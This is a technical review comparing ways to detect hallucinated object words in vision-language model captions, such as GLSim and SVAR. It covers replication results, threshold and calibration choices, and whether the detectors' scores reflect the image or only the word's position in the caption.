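Other researchers have closely reproduced the LLaVA results. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues get 83.5 per cent on MSCOCO, and Lai and colleagues get 83.2 on MSCOCO and 72.2 on Objects365. GLSim's lead over other methods is less certain. SVAR scores 74.7 per cent in Park and Li's test but 81.1 in a test by Chen and colleagues, who searched for its best layers in each model. GLSim's lead over SVAR on this model shrinks from 9.0 points to 2.4. Park and Li chose GLSim's settings on a validation set but used the published settings for the other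 methods, so part of the original lead probably came from tuning.

GLSim's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B is 11 points lower on Objects365 than on MSCOCO. Other detectors also do worse, but by different amounts. Output probability loses only 6 per cent of its lead over chance (an AUROC of 50 per cent), Internal Confidence 18, GLSim 33, SVAR 40 and ContextualLens 48. Labelling errors could contribute, but random ones alone would reduce every detector's lead by the same proportion. The higher share of hallucinated objects in Objects365 can't directly explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on that share.

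The three methods that lose the most on Objects365 all depend on the model's state at the position of the word, through its embedding or its attention. Internal Confidence, which uses a fixed word vector, loses much less. The drop is probably not due to using too many patches for small objects, because ContextualLens uses a single patch and loses more than GLSim, which uses 32. The difference between real and hallucinated words in these states seems to be weaker on Objects365, so the MSCOCO figures may not hold for other kinds of pictures.

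### Newer models

All four models in the main comparison are early designs. The results on later ones vary much more:

| Model | Tested by | GLSim, AUROC per cent | SVAR, AUROC per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Park and Li | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | Park and Li | 79.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Park and Li | 76.1 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | Park and Li | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | Chen and colleagues | 79.2 | 81.0 |
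| Gemma-4-E4B | Chen and colleagues | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Chen and colleagues | 64.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Lai and colleagues | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Lai and colleagues | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | Lai and colleagues | 67.1 | 70.4 |

GLSim beats SVAR in all of Park and Li's tests, but in only one of the six tests by others. In that test, on Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim is the best of the seven detectors that Chen and colleagues compared. The two results for Qwen3-VL-8B differ by almost 9 points. Both are based on captions of 5,000 MSCOCO images, so the difference probably comes from the choice of layers or other settings.

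Newer models hallucinate less, and the hallucinations that remain may be mainly the ones that are harder to detect. Lai and colleagues suggest this for LLaVA-RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA trained further to reduce hallucination. Only 6.7 per cent of the objects it mentions are hallucinated, and GLSim's AUROC on it is 72.4 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent on LLaVA-RLHF, another retrained version. But harder cases should also lower SVAR's score, and in Lai and colleagues' tests SVAR does slightly better on Qwen3-VL than on LLaVA-1.5, while GLSim loses 10 points.

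The architecture may be part of the reason. Qwen3-VL feeds features from the image encoder into several layers of the language model, whereas LLaVA feeds them in only at the start. Lai and colleagues think this disturbs the gradual processing of the image, because their own detector's results on Qwen3-VL vary noticeably from layer to layer. By itself, the patch term scores only 65.4 per cent on Qwen3-VL, compared with 74.2 on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the same tests. The LLaVA score is also lower than Park and Li's 78.8, although the settings appear to be the same.

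GLSim also performs worse on tasks other than captioning. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, where the answer names no object, its AUROC ranges from 58 to 70 per cent across Lai and colleagues' five models.

### What the scene term measures

The scene term compares a word with the last prompt token rather than with any image patch, yet it does slightly better than the patch term on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This needs explaining if the score is meant to show whether the image supports a word.

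The last prompt token comes after the image and before the caption, so its hidden state can contain information from every patch but none from the text the model writes. The captioning tests use the same prompt for every picture, so any difference between the hidden states for two pictures must come from the pictures. Park and Li describe the token's hidden state as a condensed summary of the image and the prompt.

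For each object word in a caption, Lai and colleagues took the highest logit-lens probability from the hidden states of all the prompt tokens and compared it with the highest from the image patches. In a picture of people skiing, the probabilities from the prompt tokens were high for "people", "snow" and "ski". They were low for "bag", which the model had hallucinated, although some patches supported it. Across their models, AUROC was at least 8 points higher with the prompt tokens than with the patches.

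They then multiplied GLSim's patch term by this prompt probability, which raised the AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 74.2 to 84.3 per cent, slightly above GLSim's 83.2. The prompt probability alone reached 80.4. Their full detector, which also compares the word's hidden state with those of the four prompt tokens that best predict it, scored 86.9 per cent on LLaVA and 81.0 on Qwen3-VL. Much of these detectors' performance therefore comes from the prompt and doesn't require comparing the word with individual patches.

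Lai and colleagues conclude that the prompt states filter out misleading visual information. The states may instead favour common objects. "Person" may get a high probability in almost any prompt state, and common objects are also more likely to be in the picture. Comparing real and hallucinated mentions of the same word across pictures would distinguish between the two explanations.

Even if the prompt states describe the picture, they can include things the model has inferred. A state that contains "party" and "cake" may also contain "dining table", whether or not the image shows one. The scene term would then measure how well a word fits what the model was already likely to write. That would help catch a word that doesn't fit, such as a handbag on a motorcycle, but not errors that come from co-occurrence.

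### Predicting an error before the first word

*HALP* provides different evidence that the prompt states contain information about coming errors. Kogilathota and colleagues had eight models answer 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, and agreed with the consensus of three people on 97 per cent of a sample of 200. *HALP*'s classifiers had to predict GPT-4's judgement from the hidden states that precede the answer.

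Averaged over the eight models, a classifier that used the final-layer state of the last prompt token had an AUROC of 87 per cent, compared with 69 per cent using either the state of the last image token or the average output of the image encoder. FastVLM-7B was the only model for which the last prompt token did worse than the last image token, at 61 per cent compared with 70.

Part of the prompt token's advantage may come from the question rather than the picture. The image token comes before the question, so it can't reflect it, and some questions are much harder than others. The models hallucinated on 47 per cent of questions about time and video but on only 7 per cent of those about recognizing attributes. A classifier could do fairly well by learning which questions are hard. That can't fully explain the results, because the AUROC is still 86 per cent among attribute-recognition questions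 alone. Among questions about time and video, however, it is 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to GLSim. In *HALP*, Kogilathota and colleagues predict whether an answer will contain an error. Every word in a caption follows the same prompt, so the state of the last prompt token alone can't distinguish a cake that is in the image from a table that isn't. GLSim scores each word differently only because each word has its own hidden state. *HALP* also uses a trained classifier, which can use information in directions that barely affect cosine similarity.

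### The context embedding as a grounding signal

*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2026) studies the same vector without training a classifier. Its "context embedding" is the final-layer hidden state of the last prompt token. GLSim also uses the final layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so its scene term compares each word with this vector. The model predicts the first word of its caption from this vector, and that word may be as uninformative as "The".

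They had InstructBLIP caption the images in AMBER, a benchmark with labels for real and hallucinated objects. They then centred the context embedding and the embedding of each object word, and measured the cosine between them. The average cosine was higher for real objects, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. This supports the scene term's premise on a second dataset, and centring makes it less likely that a direction common to all words explains the difference. But a difference in averages doesn't show how well the cosine separates individual words.

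Fazli and colleagues also tried using the context embedding to prevent hallucinations. While the model writes, they mix this vector, $c$, into the hidden state $h$ at the position that predicts the next word:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,c$$

They do this at layer 10, either with a fixed $\alpha$ or with one that grows when the model's intermediate layers assign low probability to the words ranked highest in its final output. With a fixed $\alpha$, the share of MSCOCO captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 55.2 to 35.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.6 to 32.4 per cent for InstructBLIP.

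A model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer things, so the captions' coverage of real objects also matters. On AMBER, the share of real objects mentioned fell from 50.4 to 48.6 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 but rose from 52.7 to 53.4 per cent for InstructBLIP, so saying less can't explain InstructBLIP's improvement. The method was less successful on LLaVA-NeXT, where a fixed $\alpha$ raised the share of hallucinated objects on AMBER from 9.3 to 10.0 per cent, although the varying $\alpha$ lowered it to 8.6.

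These results suggest that the context embedding contains useful information about the image, but mixing it in might also help because it keeps the hidden states close to what they were at the start of the caption, where hallucinations are rarer. Position may also affect the scene term, since a word's similarity to the last prompt token may fall as the caption moves away from the prompt. Chen and colleagues find that GLSim's score depends partly on a word's position in the caption. Du and colleagues' results also suggest that hallucinated words have unusual hidden states in general, which might make them less similar to the prompt whatever the image shows.

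One could test this by recomputing the scene term for the original caption with the last prompt token's state from a different image, keeping the prompt the same. If the AUROC stayed near 79 per cent, the scene term would not be measuring the scene. The same swap in Fazli and colleagues' method would show whether their improvement depends on having the right image.

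## From a score to a decision: thresholds, base rates and whole captions

GLSim's score is a weighted sum of cosines, whose typical size depends on the model and the layers, so a score of 0.45 for the word "cake" doesn't mean there is a 45 per cent chance of a cake in the picture. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold between real and hallucinated words. Adding 0.3 to every score would leave AUROC unchanged but could push most hallucinated words above a fixed threshold.

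A threshold chosen for one model may fail on another. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) labelled the hallucinated words in 9,000 answers from six models. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to set a threshold for output probability, then applied it to all six models. AUROC was about 67 per cent on both LLaVA and GLM-4.6V-Flash, but F1 for hallucinated words fell from 35 per cent on LLaVA to 17 per cent on GLM. Much of the drop probably comes from the base rate, the share of words that are hallucinated, which was 15.6 per cent for LLaVA and 6.4 per cent for GLM. Flagging every word would give an F1 of 27 per cent on LLaVA and 12 per cent on GLM.

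### Ways to set a threshold

The usual method is to try many thresholds on labelled words and keep the one with the highest F1. For precision $P$ and recall $R$, this is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Park and Li set GLSim's threshold this way, with real objects as the positive class.

Another option is to fix the share of answers that a person reviews. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, study models that draw a box around an object. The fifth of answers that their detector rated most suspicious contained 52 per cent of all errors, compared with 20 per cent for a random fifth. This threshold can be set without labels, but then the number of remaining errors is unknown.

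One can also look for two groups in the scores themselves. Samyoun, Xiao and Du (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models*, measure how much each patch in an object's box adds to the best cosine similarity with the object's name. They fit two bell curves to these contributions, one for patches that support the name and one for patches that don't. If the curves have means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the threshold is

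$$\tau = \lambda m_1 + (1 - \lambda) m_2$$

They flag the object if its average contribution is below $\tau$. This method needs no labels, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$. Their implementation sets the threshold at 5 per cent of the gap between the means.

Fitting two curves to GLSim's word scores would probably work poorly. If the scores for real and hallucinated words are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 83.7 per cent implies that their means are 1.4 standard deviations apart. Their combined distribution can have two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart, so the scores would form a single hump with no obvious place to set a threshold.

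### GLSim's published threshold in counts

At the threshold with the highest F1 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li report 83.1 per cent precision and 96.6 per cent recall for real objects. They don't give the number of errors, but it follows from these figures and their totals of 14,910 real and 4,121 hallucinated mentions.

Out of 1,000 mentions, about 783 are real and 217 hallucinated. GLSim accepts 96.6 per cent of the real ones, about 757, and wrongly flags about 27. Since 83.1 per cent of accepted mentions are real, it accepts 757 / 0.831 ≈ 911 mentions, of which 154 are hallucinated. It flags only 63 of the 217 hallucinations, or 29 per cent. Its accuracy is 82 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for accepting every mention.

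A higher threshold would catch more hallucinations but flag more real objects. The last three rows of this table estimate the trade-off, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread:

| Threshold | Hallucinated mentions caught, of 217 | Real mentions flagged, of 783 | Flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | – | 78% |
| Published threshold | 63 | 27 | 70% | 82% |
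| Flag 10% of real mentions | 118 | 78 | 60% | 82% |
| Flag 20% of real mentions | 153 | 157 | 49% | 78% |
| Catch 90% of hallucinations | 195 | 358 | 35% | 62% |

The estimates are probably a little optimistic, because the same assumption predicts 72 catches at the published threshold instead of 63. Even so, accuracy is a poor guide. Catching 153 hallucinations gives the same accuracy as catching none, but someone who checks captions before publication might much prefer to catch the 153.

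The base rate also affects how much a user can trust a flag. Suppose GLSim catches 29 per cent of hallucinations and flags 3.4 per cent of real mentions, whatever the base rate. On Objects365, where 41 per cent of mentions are hallucinated, 85 per cent of its flags would be correct. On LLaVA-RLAIF-V, where 6.7 per cent are hallucinated, only 38 per cent would be correct.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

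Some applications need a limit on the errors that remain. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of unsupported claims below a chosen level $\alpha$. If $K$ is the set of claims the filter keeps, and $L(c)$ is 1 for an unsupported claim and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{c \in K} L(c)\right] \le \alpha$$

*IntroConformal* (2026) applies this to scores from a model's internal signals. The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the labelled ones. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used 400 labelled examples for calibration and found that stricter targets removed more claims.

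A low hallucination rate can require discarding many real mentions. In the last row of the table above, about 5 per cent of the accepted mentions are hallucinated, but GLSim discards 46 per cent of real mentions to reach that rate. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports that a filter had to withhold more than 80 per cent of claims to guarantee a hallucination rate below 5 per cent. Its experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B used balanced sets of claims about whether objects exist, which makes the target harder to reach than when most claims are true.

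### Which class counts as positive

Park and Li report an AUPRC of 94.2 per cent for GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with real objects as the positive class. Chen and colleagues treat hallucinated objects as the positive class and report 60.7 per cent for the same method and model, although the two studies' AUROC figures are almost the same. Guessing would give an AUPRC of 78 per cent in Park and Li's test and 25 per cent in Chen and colleagues'.

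When real objects are the positive class, even a weak detector can have a high AUPRC. In Park and Li's test, output probability has an AUPRC of 84.9 per cent but an AUROC of only 63.7. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) also treats real objects as positive, and reports an AUPRC of 88.2 per cent and an AUROC of 76.6. AUPRC with hallucinations as the positive class is more informative for a user who wants to find errors.

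F1, and any threshold that maximizes it, also depends on which class counts as positive. At GLSim's published threshold, F1 is 89.3 per cent for real objects but only about 41 per cent for hallucinated ones. Accepting every mention would score 87.9 per cent for real objects, so the published threshold barely improves on having no detector by this measure. By the estimates in the table, maximizing F1 for hallucinated objects would give a much higher threshold that flags 10 to 20 per cent of real mentions.

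When errors are rare, precision and F1 for the hallucinated class can be low even if the ranking is very good. Shi and colleagues' best trained detector has an AUROC of 0.96, averaged over five models, but its F1 is 0.70. Nguyen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82 for their best classifier on LLaVA's captions and 0.41 on POPE, where only 6.1 per cent of the answers were wrong. AUROC was also lower on POPE, so the base rate isn't the only reason for the lower F1.

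### Turning a score into a probability

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 80 per cent of the words to which it gives an 80 per cent chance of being real are in fact real. A simple way to convert a similarity score $s$ is to fit a logistic curve to labelled words:

$$p(\text{real} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

As long as $a$ is positive, this doesn't change how the words rank or the AUROC. But it makes choosing a threshold easier. If missing a hallucination is four times as bad as flagging a real object, the best rule is to flag every word with less than an 80 per cent chance of being real.

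The curve depends on the base rate in the labelled data. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, handle this with two classifiers. The first uses attention and output confidence, and they train it on data rebalanced so that real and hallucinated words are equally common. The second estimates how often words are real given only their position in the caption and how often the caption repeats them. If the two give probabilities $f$ and $g$, the combined probability is

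$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1 - f)(1 - g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals give a word $f = 0.2$. If 95 per cent of words in similar places are real, the word still has an 83 per cent chance of being real. If only 60 per cent are, the chance falls to 27 per cent. One could correct a classifier built on similarity scores in the same way.

HaloProbe was 90 per cent accurate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while calling every object real was just over 84 per cent accurate. Good accuracy or AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration. *HalluScan* (2026) compares detectors for text-only models and finds that the detectors' ranking by calibration differs greatly from their ranking by AUROC.

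### From words to captions

A small share of wrong words can leave errors in a large share of captions. In Zohrabi and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5, 15.2 per cent of object mentions were hallucinated, but 51.6 per cent of captions contained at least one hallucination. Shi and colleagues found errors in 8.5 per cent of words and 57 per cent of answers.

False flags accumulate in the same way. If a detector flags 3.4 per cent of real objects and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a caption with eight real objects is

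$$1 - 0.966^8 \approx 0.24$$

The errors in one caption probably aren't independent, since an unusual picture may lower several scores together. This would concentrate the false flags in fewer captions. Captions in Park and Li's test average three real objects from MSCOCO's 80 classes, and the formula gives a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a caption of that size. A detector that scores every noun would have more chances to flag a real object. To wrongly flag only 5 per cent of captions with eight real objects, the false-flag rate per object would have to fall to 0.64 per cent. GLSim would then catch about 14 per cent of hallucinated objects, by the same normal approximation.

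Flagging a caption when any word falls below the threshold amounts to scoring the caption by its lowest word. One could instead average the word scores, which reduces noise but lets well-supported words hide a bad one. Which works better depends on the detector and on the number of errors. This table gives the AUROC for telling a caption with nine real objects from one in which some of the nine are hallucinated, if word scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread:

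| AUROC for single words | Hallucinated objects, of nine | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.7% (GLSim) | 1 | 66% | 63% |
| 83.7% (GLSim) | 3 | 82% | 84% |
| 93.5% (HaloProbe) | 1 | 80% | 69% |

With GLSim's level of noise, neither method reliably finds a caption with a single error, because one of the eight real words often has the lowest score by chance. Using the lowest score has a clear advantage only when the word-level detector is better than this.

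Correcting the flagged words may be more useful than rejecting the caption. Zohrabi and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove the objects that HaloProbe had flagged as hallucinated. The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucination fell from 51.6 to 17.6 per cent. The captions' F1 score for objects in the image stayed at about 75 per cent, so the improvement didn't come from deleting most of the content.

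### Running cost and the alternative of asking

The simplest alternative to an internal score is to ask the model "Is there a cake in the image?" for each object in its caption. Park and Li compared this with GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and also had the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B judge the captions:

| Method | Seconds per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | – | 78.3% |
| GLSim | 1.6 | 81.8% |
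| Yes-or-no questions to the same model | 8.1 | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B as judge | 9.3 | 78.6% |

GLSim is five times as fast as asking questions because it uses hidden states from the run that generated the caption. The difference could be smaller in practice, because software could process the image once and reuse the patch embeddings for every question.

GLSim is also slightly more accurate, but its threshold was tuned for F1, whereas the questioning method accepted an object whenever the model answered "yes". A threshold on the probability of "yes" might narrow the gap. The published figures for questioning are inconsistent. Park and Li report that 71 per cent of its flags were correct, but the figure calculated from its precision and recall for real objects and the object totals is about 54 per cent.

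Neither LLaVA model is a strong judge by current standards. In Shi and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, GPT-6.1-sol found hallucinated words with an F1 of 78.7 per cent, compared with 68.7 for the best classifier trained on LLaVA's hidden states. GPT-6.1-sol had an advantage because it was one of the two models that produced the labels, but Gemini-3.8-Flash, which did not, scored 78.3. Similarity scores are therefore most useful where calling a large model for every caption is too slow or expensive. They could also be used to choose which words to send to a large model. Based on the estimates for GLSim, the lowest-scoring fifth of mentions would contain a little over half of the hallucinations.

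## Whether the score depends on the image or on the word's place in the caption

When LLaVA-1.5-13B describes a photograph of a garage used as a home office, it starts with the table and chairs. Later it adds a sink, a bowl, a cup, a bottle, a spoon and a TV, all of which CHAIR labels as hallucinated. Because hallucinated objects tend to come late, a detector can do well on captions like this without using the image. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the words, so a score that dropped slightly with every token, whatever the word or image, would have the same AUROC as the word's position in the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, position has an AUROC of 83.4 per cent, and GLSim has 83.5.

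Both figures come from Chen and colleagues, who tested seven detectors on six models' captions of 5,000 MSCOCO images. Output probability and entropy use only the model's output, while Internal Confidence, ContextualLens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS use its internal signals.

### Token position as a detector

Chen and colleagues count tokens from the start of the caption to the first mention of the object and treat a higher count as a sign that the object is more likely to be hallucinated. In a second version, they divide the count by the caption's length, which requires the finished caption.

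| AUROC, per cent | Position | Relative position | ContextualLens | GLSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 83.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 69.6 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 72.7 | 53.9 | 80.2 |

ContextualLens does worse than word position on all six models. GLSim beats word position on three, but by a wide margin only on Gemma, where it leads by 8 points. A noisy copy of word position could not win by that much, so GLSim must be using other information on Gemma.

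GLSim compares more favourably with position when measured by AUPRC, with hallucinated objects as the positive class. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, GLSim scores 60.7 per cent, ContextualLens 55.5 and position 54.7. GLSim therefore puts more hallucinated objects near the top of its list of suspicious words, even though it orders pairs no better than position does. Relative position scores 59.8, almost as high as GLSim.

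The weak results on newer models could come from how those models write captions or from their hidden states. Chen and colleagues tested this by having one model write the captions and another supply the signals for detection. GLSim did worst with Qwen3-VL's hidden states, and ContextualLens with Gemma's, whichever model had written the caption. The hidden states are therefore the more likely cause. The choice of layer may also matter for ContextualLens. Chen and colleagues' formula takes the maximum over all layers, but their settings for MSCOCO list a single layer per model. If those settings are right, the score on Gemma comes from layer 10 alone.

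A word's position in the caption is a weaker detector on Objects365. It averages 66.0 per cent over the six models, compared with 71.4 for GLSim and 61.8 for ContextualLens. GLSim beats position on every model except InstructBLIP. ContextualLens scores 40.3 per cent on Gemma, which is worse than guessing.

This may partly explain why similarity scores do worse on Objects365 than on MSCOCO. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lead over chance is 31 per cent smaller on Objects365 for the word's position, 30 per cent smaller for ContextualLens and 24 per cent smaller for GLSim, but only 12 per cent smaller for output probability. Internal Confidence doesn't depend on the word's position, yet its lead is 41 per cent smaller, so something else must also make Objects365 harder.

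The main results held when Chen and colleagues sampled captions at random with three seeds, and when they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove words that did not refer to objects in the picture. They report that the results also held for a prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first, but for LLaVA-1.5-7B every number under that prompt is identical to the original one, so they may have scored the same captions twice.

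### The replicated and the original figures

Park and Li did not include position in their comparison. Here are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO next to the replication:

| AUROC, per cent | Park and Li's test | Replication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLSim | 83.7 | 83.5 | -0.2 |
| ContextualLens | 75.4 | 79.3 | +3.9 |
| Internal Confidence | 72.9 | 78.6 | +5.7 |
| SVAR | 74.7 | 81.1 | +6.4 |
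| Output probability | 63.7 | 72.4 | +8.7 |

These are the first published figures for ContextualLens on objects in captions, since Phukan and colleagues had tested it on answers to questions.

GLSim's result replicates almost exactly, but every other method does better than before. Tuning can't explain this, because Chen and colleagues used the published settings for LLaVA, including layers 5 to 18 for SVAR, and output probability has no settings to tune. They did match words to tokens more carefully than earlier code, which took the first place where an object's token appeared and so could score "tablecloth" instead of "table". But such mismatches should have hurt GLSim too, so the cause remains unclear.

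GLSim was well ahead of every other method in the original comparison. In the replication, it is slightly behind PAS, which scores 84.0, and level with a score based on the word's position in the caption.

### Deleting and replacing the earlier sentences

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of ContextualLens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the word's position in the caption. For Internal Confidence and the two output-based methods, the correlation is at most 0.43. A high correlation doesn't prove that a detector relies on position, because even a perfect detector would rate late words as more suspicious if most hallucinations came late. But in Chen and colleagues' examples, GLSim and, to a lesser degree, ContextualLens tend to rate the same object as less well supported when the caption mentions it again.

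To test for reliance on position, Chen and colleagues edited the captions and recomputed the scores. They used objects from the fifth sentence onwards and made two changes:

1. They deleted all the sentences before the one with the object. This moves the object close to the start and removes the earlier content.
2. They replaced each earlier sentence with a generic one of similar length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. This removes most of the content but leaves the object in about the same place.

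The part due to position is the effect of deletion minus the effect of replacement. If deletion raises an object's grounding score by 1.0 standard deviation and replacement raises it by 0.8, position accounts for 0.2, or 20 per cent of the rise from deletion.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleting the text before an object word raised the object's support score under all four methods that correlate with position. Position accounted for about 20 per cent of the shift for ContextualLens, 67 per cent for GLSim, 93 per cent for SVAR and 98 per cent for PAS. Output probability fell, probably because a word is harder to predict without the preceding text.

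Neither edit changes the picture or whether the object is in it, so for a detector of absent objects, ContextualLens's entire shift is an error. The low figure understates this error because it leaves out the other 80 per cent of the shift, which comes from the content of the earlier text.

GLSim's greater dependence on position may come from its scene term, if word embeddings become less similar to the last prompt token's embedding as the caption gets longer. The choice of layers may also matter, since GLSim uses layers near the output and ContextualLens uses layer 25 of 40. Running the deletion test on the scene and patch terms separately would show which explanation is right.

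These percentages divide up a shift in the score, so they don't show that 67 per cent of GLSim's success as a detector comes from position. They also apply only to late objects. The replacement sentences still have some content, since they mention lighting, textures and the foreground. Chen and colleagues found less direct dependence on position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma.

### Replacing the picture with a grey one

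Chen and colleagues replaced each picture with a uniform grey one, kept the original captions and labels, and recomputed the scores. A detector that uses the image should fail on this test, but one that relies only on a word's position should do as well as before, because the words haven't moved.

SVAR and PAS lost very little on the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. Output probability, entropy and Internal Confidence dropped to chance or below on LLaVA-1.5-13B. ContextualLens and GLSim ended up just above chance. This also held for the other models except Gemma, where ContextualLens was close to chance even with the original image.

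This is the best evidence that the similarity scores depend on the image. If GLSim mainly measured a word's position in the caption, its AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-13B should have stayed near 51 per cent. That is the AUPRC from using position to detect hallucinations, compared with 23 per cent for chance.

The result is hard to reconcile with the deletion test, in which GLSim's score did drift with position. The drift might occur only when the image has content. Words late in a caption may carry less information about the image than early ones, and that difference would disappear with a plain grey square. Or the grey square may disturb the hidden states so much that noise hides the drift.

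The second possibility would weaken the evidence, because a detector can fail on strange input even if it never used the original picture to check for each object. Replacing the picture with an unrelated photograph would be a better test. The patches would then be normal input for the model, and a score that depends on whether the object is in the picture should still drop.

### Asking for small objects first

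Captions usually begin with the largest and most obvious things. Small objects come later and are harder to recognize, which Chen and colleagues suggest is one reason a word's position in the caption predicts errors. They therefore changed the order by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first.

LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. To keep the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues scored only objects that the model mentioned under both prompts. A word's position in the caption did no better than the output-based methods. The two attention methods, SVAR and PAS, were near chance, and ContextualLens, GLSim and Internal Confidence all did better than they did.

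The effect was also strong on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but weaker on the three newer models. Users who can't control the prompt, or who want to check short answers rather than captions, therefore have a reason to prefer similarity over attention, even though SVAR has the highest average AUROC on ordinary captions.

### Which errors the scores catch

Chen and colleagues also used the grey picture to sort the hallucinations into language-based errors, which the model still makes when the picture is grey, and image-sensitive ones, which it doesn't.

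In LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal methods detected language-based errors better than output probability and entropy did, by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On image-sensitive errors, the output-based methods matched the best internal method and beat some of the others by up to 11 points.

Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the internal methods may lack sensitivity to the image. That seems right for SVAR and PAS, whose scores hardly change when the picture is made grey. But we would expect the same result from similarity scores that do check the image. If the model writes "fork" because forks go with plates, nothing in the picture should match the word, and its similarity should be low. If the model has mistaken something in the picture for a fork, the patches may resemble one. The split therefore fits both explanations of the similarity scores' success. A word's position can also detect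 language-based errors better than the output-based methods do, so an image check isn't needed to explain the similarity scores' advantage there.

### How position can mislead averages

Zohrabi and colleagues found that accounting for a word's position can even reverse a comparison between real and hallucinated words. They measured attention from object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions to the image, using the 20 most attended patches in layers 5 to 18. On average, attention was higher for real objects, as the paper that introduced SVAR had reported. But at most positions, it was at least as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones.

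This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that real words have an attention of 0.30 early in the caption and 0.10 late, and that hallucinated words have slightly more in both places, 0.32 and 0.12. If 80 per cent of real words come early but only 20 per cent of hallucinated ones do, the averages are

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.26, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.32 + 0.8 \times 0.12 = 0.16$$

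Real words come out well ahead, although they have less attention at both positions.

Repetition has a similar effect. First mentions attend more to the image than later ones, and hallucinated objects are usually mentioned only once. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Repetition shouldn't affect the GLSim and ContextualLens results above, because Park and Li, and Chen and colleagues, score only first mentions.

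The same problem could affect Du and colleagues' finding that hallucinated words are less similar than real ones to both the image and the preceding text. They averaged over all words in each group without matching them by position. Late words are compared with an average over more preceding tokens, which alone could change the cosine. Low similarity to the text may therefore reflect a word's late position rather than hallucination, which would weaken the case that hallucinated words have unusual hidden states in general. This argument doesn't apply to the image comparison, because the image average covers the same patches however long the caption is, but they didn't match words by position there either.

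Du and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA invents a bench and a clock in a picture of a skateboarder:

| Word | Similarity to the text | Similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Bench (hallucinated) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Clock (hallucinated) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Fence (real) | 0.54 | 0.36 |

All three words come late in their captions, so position is not an obvious explanation. But "fence" comes from a different caption, which the model generated while Du and colleagues' method, ROT, was rotating its hidden states towards the text and image averages. This rotation raises the similarities by design, so the comparison is unfair.

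ROT rotates a word's hidden state in the middle layers if its combined similarity to the two averages is too low, then smooths the later layers by mixing each layer's state with the previous layer's. This lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 54.4 to 33.0 per cent. The captions became slightly longer, so ROT doesn't work by ending them before the late errors. However, smoothing alone, which doesn't use the similarities, lowered the share to 40.5 per cent, so the improvement is only weak evidence that low similarity causes hallucinations.

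### What similarity adds to position

To see whether the detectors provide information beyond position, Chen and colleagues trained a series of logistic regressions on 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. They started with position alone and added the other scores in groups. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| Scores in the classifier | AUPRC, per cent |
|---|---|
| Position | 51 |
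| + SVAR and PAS | 53 |
| + ContextualLens and GLSim | 61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 66 |
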